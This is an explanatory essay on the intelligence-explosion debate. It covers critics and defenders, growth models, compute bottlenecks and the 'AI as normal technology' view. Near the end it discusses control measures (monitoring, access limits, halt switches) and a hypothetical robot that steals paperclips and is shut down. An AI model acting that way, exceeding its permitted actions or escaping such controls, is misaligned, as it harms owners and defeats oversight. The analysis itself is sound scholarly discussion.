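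Suppose the problem is to predict the fourth toss of a coin from the first three. There are sixteen possible sequences of four tosses, and any three opening tosses begin exactly two of them, one ending in heads and one in tails. So any rule for predicting the fourth toss from the first three is right for exactly eight of the sixteen sequences. Predicting more of the same does no better than predicting the opposite. Chollet concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human.

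Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The average in the theorem treats every possible sequence as equally likely. Someone who believed that would watch a coin land heads a thousand times in a row and still give even odds on the next toss. The real world has many patterns, and a problem-solver only has to do well in a world like ours.

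He compared two ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One always gives heads a probability of 0.73. The other is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with no opinion about the bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this probability of heads:

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before any tosses, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, a fixed guess of 73 percent is exactly right from the start, while Laplace's rule takes a couple of hundred tosses to get close. But if the coin lands heads only 7 percent of the time, the estimate from Laplace's rule will approach that figure too. A gambler who trusted the fixed guess would then keep betting on heads and lose 93 percent of the time, while one who followed Laplace's rule would soon switch to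 tails and lose only 7 percent of the time.

Laplace's rule is the more general of the two, and its only disadvantage is a slower start on one particular coin. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a one-in-three chance on each toss, but a person sees the pattern and predicts every toss. Yudkowsky ranked Solomonoff induction above people. It is an ideal method that can learn any pattern a short computer program could generate. He is right that the theorem doesn't rule out a machine more general than we are. But no real computer can run Solomonoff induction, so his ranking doesn't show how much more general than people a real machine could be.

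Because the theorem ignores how likely each problem is, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel defended a looser principle on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that no organism could be hardier than a tardigrade, hunt better than a pack of orcas and multiply faster than bacteria. Similarly, no single neural network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, tell a funny story and factor enormous numbers, because training it for one task would handicap it at others. One of his readers replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and people may be far from it. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that many of the trade-offs Kelly and Hoel had in mind are specific to evolved brains, and that machines need not share them.

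### General-purpose models in 2026

In 2017 Hoel pointed out how hard it was to get a network trained on one task to do well at another. In a later note to his essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, he accepts that single systems now do very well at many tasks. He expects to see human-equivalent AI in his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

General-purpose models have since become much better than passable. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The decades-old problem asks whether every operation of a certain well-behaved kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), mentions two other results, AI-assisted progress on the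 Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

General-purpose language models can do more than mathematics, which alone would be poor evidence of generality. They also write software, answer questions about photographs and control robots. In a November 2026 test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra successfully steered a simulated humanoid robot in 61 of 100 attempts. Chollet fairly called the AI of 2017 "hyper specialized", but that description no longer fits such systems.

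Chollet has a possible defence in an argument he made in 2019. As Krakauer summarises it, test scores measure skill, which developers can gain with enough training data, and skill isn't the same as intelligence. This is a serious objection to treating high scores on familiar kinds of question as evidence of intelligence. It is less convincing when applied to a proof that nobody had found before, because the training data could not have contained it.

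*Humanity's First Exam* shows where the abilities of these models are still uneven. Its 544 questions are supposed to be easy for people and embarrassing for AI. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in trials. They then tested eighteen models, and the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and to test consistency, the researchers counted a group as passed only if a model answered every variant correctly four times. The top five passed an average of 86 percent of the groups.

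The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time on single tries. If its mistakes were random, it would get all sixteen answers right only about 70 percent of the time. It did so 92 percent of the time because most of its mistakes were on the same few questions. They therefore look more like blind spots than random errors. Weaker models often had blind spots and were erratic as well.

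Visual perception errors make up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning does little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

People and the models found different questions hard. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the tasks people did best, but the models did poorly on them. Across nineteen types of question, the correlation between human and machine accuracy was −0.64. Choosing questions that models had failed may exaggerate the contrast, but the result is still good evidence for Kevin Kelly's claim that people and machines can't be properly ranked on a single scale.

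It isn't good evidence that "smarter than humans" means nothing. People working without tools correctly answered 91 percent of the sample they were given on a single try, so the best models did at least as well as people on questions designed to expose the models' weaknesses. Nobody tested whether people could give sixteen correct answers. A few absurd mistakes also don't prove that a machine lacks general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we don't draw that conclusion about people when an optical illusion fools them.

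The claims that AI must stay specialised and that a general system must be mediocre have turned out to be wrong. The critics are still right that intelligence is uneven across skills and that there is no neutral way to add those skills up into a single measure. No one has yet built a machine that, like Felten's centre fielders, beats people at every component skill.

### Bodies, upbringing and culture

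Chollet's deeper objection was that believers in the explosion imagined intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve by itself. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, because it is suited to a body with hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, never acquire language or other human behaviour. Chollet argued that improving the brain alone is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

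Ceglowski made the point with *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways. One of them is a brilliant professor, but together they can't build a boat. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he said in the Idle Words talk, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again. He also thought an AI would need something like a childhood, in which it learned from people at the speed people live, perhaps for decades.

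The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took the argument furthest in his 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. In a passage that Brain Networks Laboratory's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter?* (2021) reprints, he writes that people are no more intelligent than they used to be, but they have better tools for thinking, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, and they use those tools to invent better ones. Chiang argues that this is how recursive self-improvement works, and that it happens in civilisations rather than in individuals.

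In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepts that the part of the human brain that controls movement might fail in an octopus's body. But he argues that people could learn to operate an octopus-shaped robot from a console, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes, and notes that people have walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do. He also argues that the feral children's fate doesn't show how much of intelligence is stored in culture, or that engineers couldn't build a mind that depended less on culture. Human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to prepare the brain for anything else.

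Yudkowsky's best evidence was AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind had announced that autumn. Human players had built up knowledge of Go over many centuries, and the program's predecessor, AlphaGo, began by learning from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a more general system couldn't overtake human science in the same way. He also doubted that crowds think as well as Chollet supposed, because people share their thoughts so slowly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players.

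AlphaGo Zero shows that a single program can surpass a civilisation's accumulated knowledge of a subject, but Go is unusually well suited to this. The program had the complete rules and could easily determine who had won as soon as each game ended. Mathematics has a similar advantage, because a computer can check a proof. An AI has no comparably quick and easy way to check whether a drug works.

Today's language models partly vindicate Chollet and Chiang. The models learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, including the bookkeeping and the coordinates, rather than working everything out for themselves as AlphaGo Zero did. But that also makes them much less like castaways, because every copy of a model starts with most of what the original learned. No human child starts with that knowledge. The models still depend on other people's factories for chips, so Ceglowski's example of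 the stranded engineers is a better argument about hardware than about knowledge.

### Whether cleverness brings power

Ceglowski doubted that a machine would get its way even if it became much more intelligent than people. In his Idle Words talk, he said that Stephen Hawking could study his cat for years and still not talk it into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would also have only talk to rely on. Einstein was able-bodied, but he would have had to use force, and the cat would have fought hard. By Ceglowski's account, when Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to massacre emus in the 1930s, the emus scattered and won.

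These jokes show that intelligence doesn't guarantee success in every contest, but not that it matters little in the long run. People still decide where cats live, and people rather than emus govern Australia.

Ceglowski also doubted that a very intelligent machine would try to take over anything. The smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. An AI with complex motives might likewise do very little, or spend its time writing poems about paper clips. This is possible, and Chalmers also thought a lack of motivation might prevent an explosion. But it's little comfort if a company trains its AI to pursue goals or orders it to do research. Ceglowski also pointed out that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they are unlikely to give a self-improving machine the right values on the first attempt. This argument supports people who fear superintelligence,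 who say much the same thing.

Chollet argued that if intelligence gave power in proportion, people with exceptional IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and take over the world, and they don't. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human could. He also imagined showing the design for an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house because nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. A superior intelligence might use methods that look equally senseless to us.

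The comparison with chimpanzees is strong evidence that a large difference in intelligence can lead to a large difference in power, but weaker evidence that this can happen fast. People and chimpanzees differ in culture as well as in brains, and people had no rockets for most of human history.

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking hard about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, which can go no faster than the cells grow. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, and checking what they left out takes real time. Kelly did expect AI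 to speed up discovery significantly, but he denied that it would make discovery instant.

Yudkowsky answers that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a great deal of it. Perhaps a better mind would learn as much from ten experiments as we learn from a thousand. But he allowed for some waiting, and guessed in the MIRI reply that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers, they might progress only fifty times faster.

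The mathematical results of 2026 can't settle this disagreement, because mathematics is the subject in which thinkism comes closest to being true. A mathematician needs no cells or colliders, so the results show how far thinking can go without experiments. An AI researcher is somewhere between the mathematician and the biologist, because finding out whether an idea works requires training models on real chips.

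### Chiang on God and IQ

Chiang's essay begins with the ontological argument, a medieval proof of God's existence. In this argument, God is by definition the greatest being anyone can conceive of, and a being that exists is greater than one that doesn't, so God must exist. The technology site The Mac Observer reported that Chiang thought the singularity depended on a similar trick. The intelligence explosion seems to follow from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

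Chiang's comparison with the ontological argument is only half fair. That argument tries to prove that something exists, whereas Good asked what would happen if somebody built his machine, and gave separate reasons to think somebody would. But Chiang is right that Good's argument relies too much on his definition, which leaves open how hard the next improvement would be.

Chiang illustrated this with IQ scores. Many people have an IQ of 130, and some have an IQ of 160. In a passage that The Intrinsic Perspective quotes, he observes that none of them has been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which should be easier than creating a superintelligence. None of them can even make an animal more intelligent. He therefore sees no reason to assume that a machine with an IQ of 300 would know how to build one with an IQ of 350.

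Hoel shared Chiang's conclusion but said he didn't really buy this sort of argument, and there is a good reason to doubt it. Engineers can take a neural network apart, change it and run it again a thousand times to see what works, which nobody can do with a living brain. The people who built AlphaGo Zero couldn't play Go anywhere near as well as it did; they only had to know how to train it. So people can build a machine that is better than they are at a difficult intellectual task, and designing AI may be another such task.

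In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, the blogger cowtrix replied to Chiang more simply that the machine could take smaller steps. It doesn't need to get from 300 to 350 all at once if it can get to 301, because the machine at 301 can then work on the next step. This would keep the process going, but wouldn't make it explode if the gains shrink each time.

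## Critics who say the growth would slow

Some critics think AI's improvements to itself would keep getting smaller, and so would not add up to an explosion. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues this at length. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a real quantity and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts that they would then keep improving fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

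Most defenders imagine a machine hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. At 2 percent growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most models of an intelligence explosion, including Bostrom's eighteen-month example, therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

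### Thorstad's five reasons

Growth like that is so unusual that Thorstad asks for unusually strong evidence before believing in it. He argues that showing nothing rules it out isn't enough. His demand is reasonable, but it applies mainly to the extreme version of the story. Someone who expects AI to triple the speed of AI research for a few years is claiming much less and needs less evidence.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. Chipmakers kept up Moore's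 law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971.

AI systems that do research might escape part of this problem. People have to master more and more existing knowledge before they can add to it, and machines are good at storing knowledge. But Thorstad thinks the main difficulty is that once the easy discoveries have been made, only hard ones remain, for humans and machines alike.

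His third reason is bottlenecks. Suppose a program takes ten hours to run, and engineers can speed up all but one hour of its work. If they make the other nine hours of work a thousand times faster, the program still takes an hour and half a minute, and it can never run more than ten times as fast as before. Self-improving AI may have similar bottlenecks, since someone has to mine materials, build chip factories and generate electricity. In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200.

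Thorstad also points to physical and financial limits on hardware. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes them overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He accepts that engineers may get around some of these limits, but he expects progress to slow while they try. These examples are all about hardware, so they leave open how much software could improve.

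Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

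For chess and Go, that result depends on the scale. Strength in both games is usually given as an Elo rating, and Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points a decade improves its rating linearly but its odds exponentially. This point doesn't obviously extend to weather forecasts or oil reservoirs, and Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that does rise exponentially. They could name the amount of research that AI systems can do, which matters more to the laboratory version of the story than any test score.

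### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was that Turing could design a computer and an average person could not. Thorstad objects that this is a single early example and that it confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could reply that his argument only requires that design skill grow. But then it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any design skill, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person.

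Bostrom gave several reasons to think that AI might be easy to improve once it reached the human level. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but modest. Engineers could simplify a computer copy of a human brain, give a machine more to read, or run it on more hardware. Each would help, but perhaps not nearly enough. Thorstad notes that humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress, and that it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent. This point is weaker than the others because a machine could read the whole library, which no person has done.

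Bostrom also suggested that a single missing idea might be holding AI back, or that a machine might suddenly become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad regards these as hopes that the explosion will happen, and says Bostrom offered no evidence that either is likely. Besides disputing Bostrom's assumption that research effort on chips stayed constant, Thorstad denies that machines' intelligence doubled every eighteen months just because their hardware did. If improvement has been getting harder, Bostrom's own equation may not even produce exponential growth.

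### The population that was due to become infinite

A curve can fit the past very well and still be wrong about the future. Thorstad gives the example of a model from 1960 in which the world's population becomes infinite in 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population in their equation grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square, so it reaches infinity in finite time.

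They gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. When it arrived, Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way.

A population that follows this kind of curve doubles each time the number of years remaining halves. There were about 3 billion people in 1960, with 66 years to go, so the population should have doubled by about 1993, again by about 2010, and again by about 2018. The first doubling came more or less on time. As late as 1987, *Science* published an article by Umpleby called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But from about 1993 the model became less accurate, because people were choosing to have fewer children. Hektoen International puts the world's population at 8.3 billion in March 2026 and reports that the United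 Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The model had worked for the two thousand years before its publication and the three decades after it, so its later failure is a strong warning against extending a curve just because it fits. But the reason it failed helps the critics' case less. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the growth as a loop in which more people produced better technology, which then supported more people. The loop broke when better technology stopped leading to more people. Alexander suggests that AI could restart it by turning money directly into researchers.

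### Chollet's linear science

Five years before his essay on the intelligence explosion, Chollet argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science already shows what happens to a self-improving system, because each discovery gives later scientists better tools. The number of scientists doubled about every fifty years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold in fifty years. Computers became about a million times faster after 1960. Yet in his judgement, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He concluded that science makes linear progress even though its resources grow exponentially.

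This was largely Chollet's impression, although he later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data. He also simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and made the most important remaining discoveries they could. On average, the first researcher's discoveries totaled 801 points of importance, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet took this to show that discovery gets exponentially harder.

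His figures don't show that. The running totals, 801, 1,111 and 1,357, rise almost exactly with the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, progress also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until the field starts to run out of discoveries.

Chollet then imagined an AI that researches AI and builds each discovery into itself. Its discoveries make it faster, but he assumed that each is worth less than the last by a constant factor. Their total value therefore levels off, and the AI's rate of progress falls towards zero "like that of a frustrated grad student". This result follows from his assumption, and the simulation is poor evidence that the assumption is true. He admitted that progress might be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make, and he advised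 readers to treat the model as something they had read on "a random blog".

In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed linearly, but he attributes this mostly to human institutions. He adds that each generation of people has to learn everything from scratch, whereas an AI can copy what it knows. He therefore doubts that the history of science is much of a guide to how machines would progress. He is right that machines would avoid some human problems, but he gives little evidence that bureaucracy is a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the remaining discoveries.

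Chollet went further in 2017, when he wrote that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the world economy, which has grown exponentially. This refutes Chollet's general claim, but exponential growth of a few percent a year is not an explosion. Chollet also wrote the same year that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920, which is hard to defend after the AI proofs of 2026.

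### When growth explodes

Diminishing returns slow the loop down, and extra AI researchers speed it up. To find out which effect wins, economists often use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is how capable an AI is, or how efficiently it uses computing power, and k sets the speed at the start. The exponent r determines how much faster A improves as it gets larger. If r is 0, A grows at a constant rate. If r is between 0 and 1, A's growth speeds up but stays slower than exponential. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, and if r is above 1, A grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date.

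Small differences in r greatly change how fast A grows. Suppose A starts at 1 and at first improves by 1 unit a year. If r is 0.5, A takes 61 years to grow a thousandfold. If r is 1, it takes 6.9 years. If r is 1.5, it takes just over 1.9 years, and A reaches infinity after two years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how r depends on the two effects. Economists who study growth often write

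dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much, but if it is ½, doubling the output takes four times as many. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When AI does the research, L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. If C stays fixed, putting this into the equation gives

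dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β),

so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. Chollet's square-root law corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2. That makes r zero, so an AI improving itself under that law would make steady, linear progress.

Thorstad's figure for computer chips, on the other hand, points towards an explosion. Moore's law produced about 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014, while the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, or only about 14 percent from one doubling to the next. If AI systems had been doing all the work on those chips, each doubling would also have roughly doubled the amount of research they could do. In the equation, β is about a fifth of λ, and r is well above 1.

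This calculation leaves out the factories and money that chipmakers need as well as researchers, and it assumes that twice the transistors means twice the research, so it doesn't show that an explosion would have happened. But critics need to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI can add researchers to deal with it, not only that it grows.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop in which each model improves the next by more than the last one did, without friction building up. It expects friction, and predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, though still fast enough to destabilise society within a few years.

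### Why infinity needs ever-shorter turns

With the equation dA/dt = kA^r, anything that grows faster than an exponential reaches infinity. In August 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* showed that this isn't true in general. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A, with the solution A(t) = A₀^(e^t).

If A starts at 10, it is about 523 after one unit of time, 24 million after two, and over a hundred billion billion after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is never infinite. AI research might follow this equation if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number.

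In equations that treat improvement as continuous, only a narrow range of cases lies between exponential growth and infinity. But real improvement comes in turns, and each turn takes time. Suppose that the first turn of the loop takes six months and that, as in Yudkowsky's calculation of 1997, each later turn takes half as long as the one before:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

If turns of self-improvement get shorter quickly enough, infinitely many fit into a year. The AI's capability would then reach infinity by the end of the year, even if each turn added only one unit. If every turn takes six months, only twenty fit into a decade, and the AI's capability after ten years would be finite even if each turn multiplied it by a trillion.

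A singularity also requires the turns to shorten quickly enough. If the nth turn takes 6/n months, so that the first four take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, the total length of the turns grows without limit and A never reaches infinity. Growth would still be extremely fast, with the first hundred turns taking only about 31 months and the first million little more than seven years.

AI developers are very unlikely to be able to cut the time each round of improvement takes to almost nothing, since some of the work, such as replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology, could take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops, such as an AI redesigning the software around a model, to run out of improvements soon if the slower ones make no progress.

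A few measures could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on some kind of task, the average time between its mistakes on that task becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100 percent, and it may still be bad at everything else.

### Whether computing power would hold the researchers back

Thorstad's bottleneck argument applies most directly to experiments. Testing ideas takes computing power, so a million brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues more generally that a cleverer agent can choose better experiments but can't make each one finish sooner. He thinks this limit is weaker in purely digital work.

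Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace computing power in AI research. They compiled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of each company's staff, wages, computing costs and research computing. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of people and chips as the relative prices changed.

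The result is a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads a company to use 2 percent more computing power per employee. If it is above 1, thinking and computing can replace each other fairly easily, and whether growth explodes depends on r, as before. If it is below 1, neither is a good substitute for the other, so adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips helps less and less.

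In their first version, Whitfill and Wu used computing power itself as the research input and got an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that chips would not be a serious bottleneck. In the second, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and got −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

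The two versions disagree because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing rather than staff. If they were buying raw computing power, they were switching to something that was getting cheaper, which suggests it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the companies were buying experiments, they were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because staff couldn't replace it.

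Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most cases, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, but the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing. When they used a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 but not statistically distinguishable from it.

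If the second version is right, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require ideas to become easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion alone. The bottleneck would matter less if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. AI companies also keep buying chips, so a shortage would more likely tie progress to the supply of chips than stop it.

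### A large but finite jump

Ord sketches a possible course in which growth never becomes infinite. At first, human researchers improve AI at an exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Later, it levels off as improvements run out.

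Nobody knows how intelligent an AI would be by the time its growth stopped. Progress might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, all of which could be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. It might also stop much sooner because of a flaw in the AI that started the process. Measuring the early growth wouldn't show where it would end. If an AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the rate kept rising like that, its growth would eventually outpace any exponential without ever reaching infinity, but the rate might not keep rising.

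A limit on growth can also be too high to protect anyone. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky compares this to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still too hot to survive in a fireproof suit. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. He objects to the claim that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude.

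AI could be dangerous well before that. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast but doesn't otherwise change the curve of progress. There would be no explosion, but every year would bring ten years of progress. Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck, in which engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of the work, still allows a nearly tenfold speedup.

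## Critics who say AI will change the world gradually, as other technologies have

Even if AI made research ten times as fast, hospitals, courts and factories would not change ten times as fast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, base their alternative to the superintelligence story on this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. *AI 2027* had come out two weeks earlier, and readers have contrasted the two works ever since.

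When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will arrive over decades because people and institutions change slowly. A normal technology can still be important. They count electricity and the internet as examples, and they think AI may automate most intellectual work in the long run. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called the surge strange, because they expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly.

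### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into products. Individuals then adopt the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides he presented at the World Bank, Narayanan uses software as the example. The large language model is the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, and people who make simple apps with it are the early adopters. Extreme personalisation of software would come last.

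Different things limit the speed of each stage. Inventors need computing power, and they tend to pursue the same fashionable ideas. AI researchers, for example, neglected neural networks for decades.

Products take a long time to develop when their mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, took a few hours to teach itself chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next improvement. But no company could let half-trained cars crash millions of times, so the process took over two decades. Products can also pass their tests and then fail in real use. The medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its clues was whether a doctor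 had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognized the condition.

People also take time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, pictures or code, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. AI as Normal Technology argues that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

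Reorganising work can take the longest. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners made large gains only after they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed people.

Electricity needed wires and new buildings, though, while a new AI model can reach every phone on the day its maker releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it mostly makes diffusion feel faster, since everyone has to keep deciding whether to use each new feature.

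They have since worked on one of the obstacles, reliability, in more detail. In February 2026 the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, reported that they had helped write a paper on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The paper recommends measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. For example, a travel agency can't leave an agent unsupervised if it books the right flight nine times out of ten but nobody can predict which booking will be wrong.

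### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Chiang, they think people owe their growing power to better knowledge and tools, not to better brains, and they see AI as another such tool. They therefore think an AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

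"AI as Normal Technology" concedes that in chess, a person working with a machine can do little better than obey it. It argues that few real tasks are like chess, because few depend so heavily on speed. For example, it predicts that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But chess may be less exceptional than the paper suggests. When Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, the people involved mainly checked the proof.

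Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power leads them to a different approach to safety. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a highly capable AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power by auditing and monitoring it, limiting what it can reach, and building in switches that halt it when something goes wrong. They also expect businesses to be cautious out of self-interest. If a robot sent to get paperclips tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

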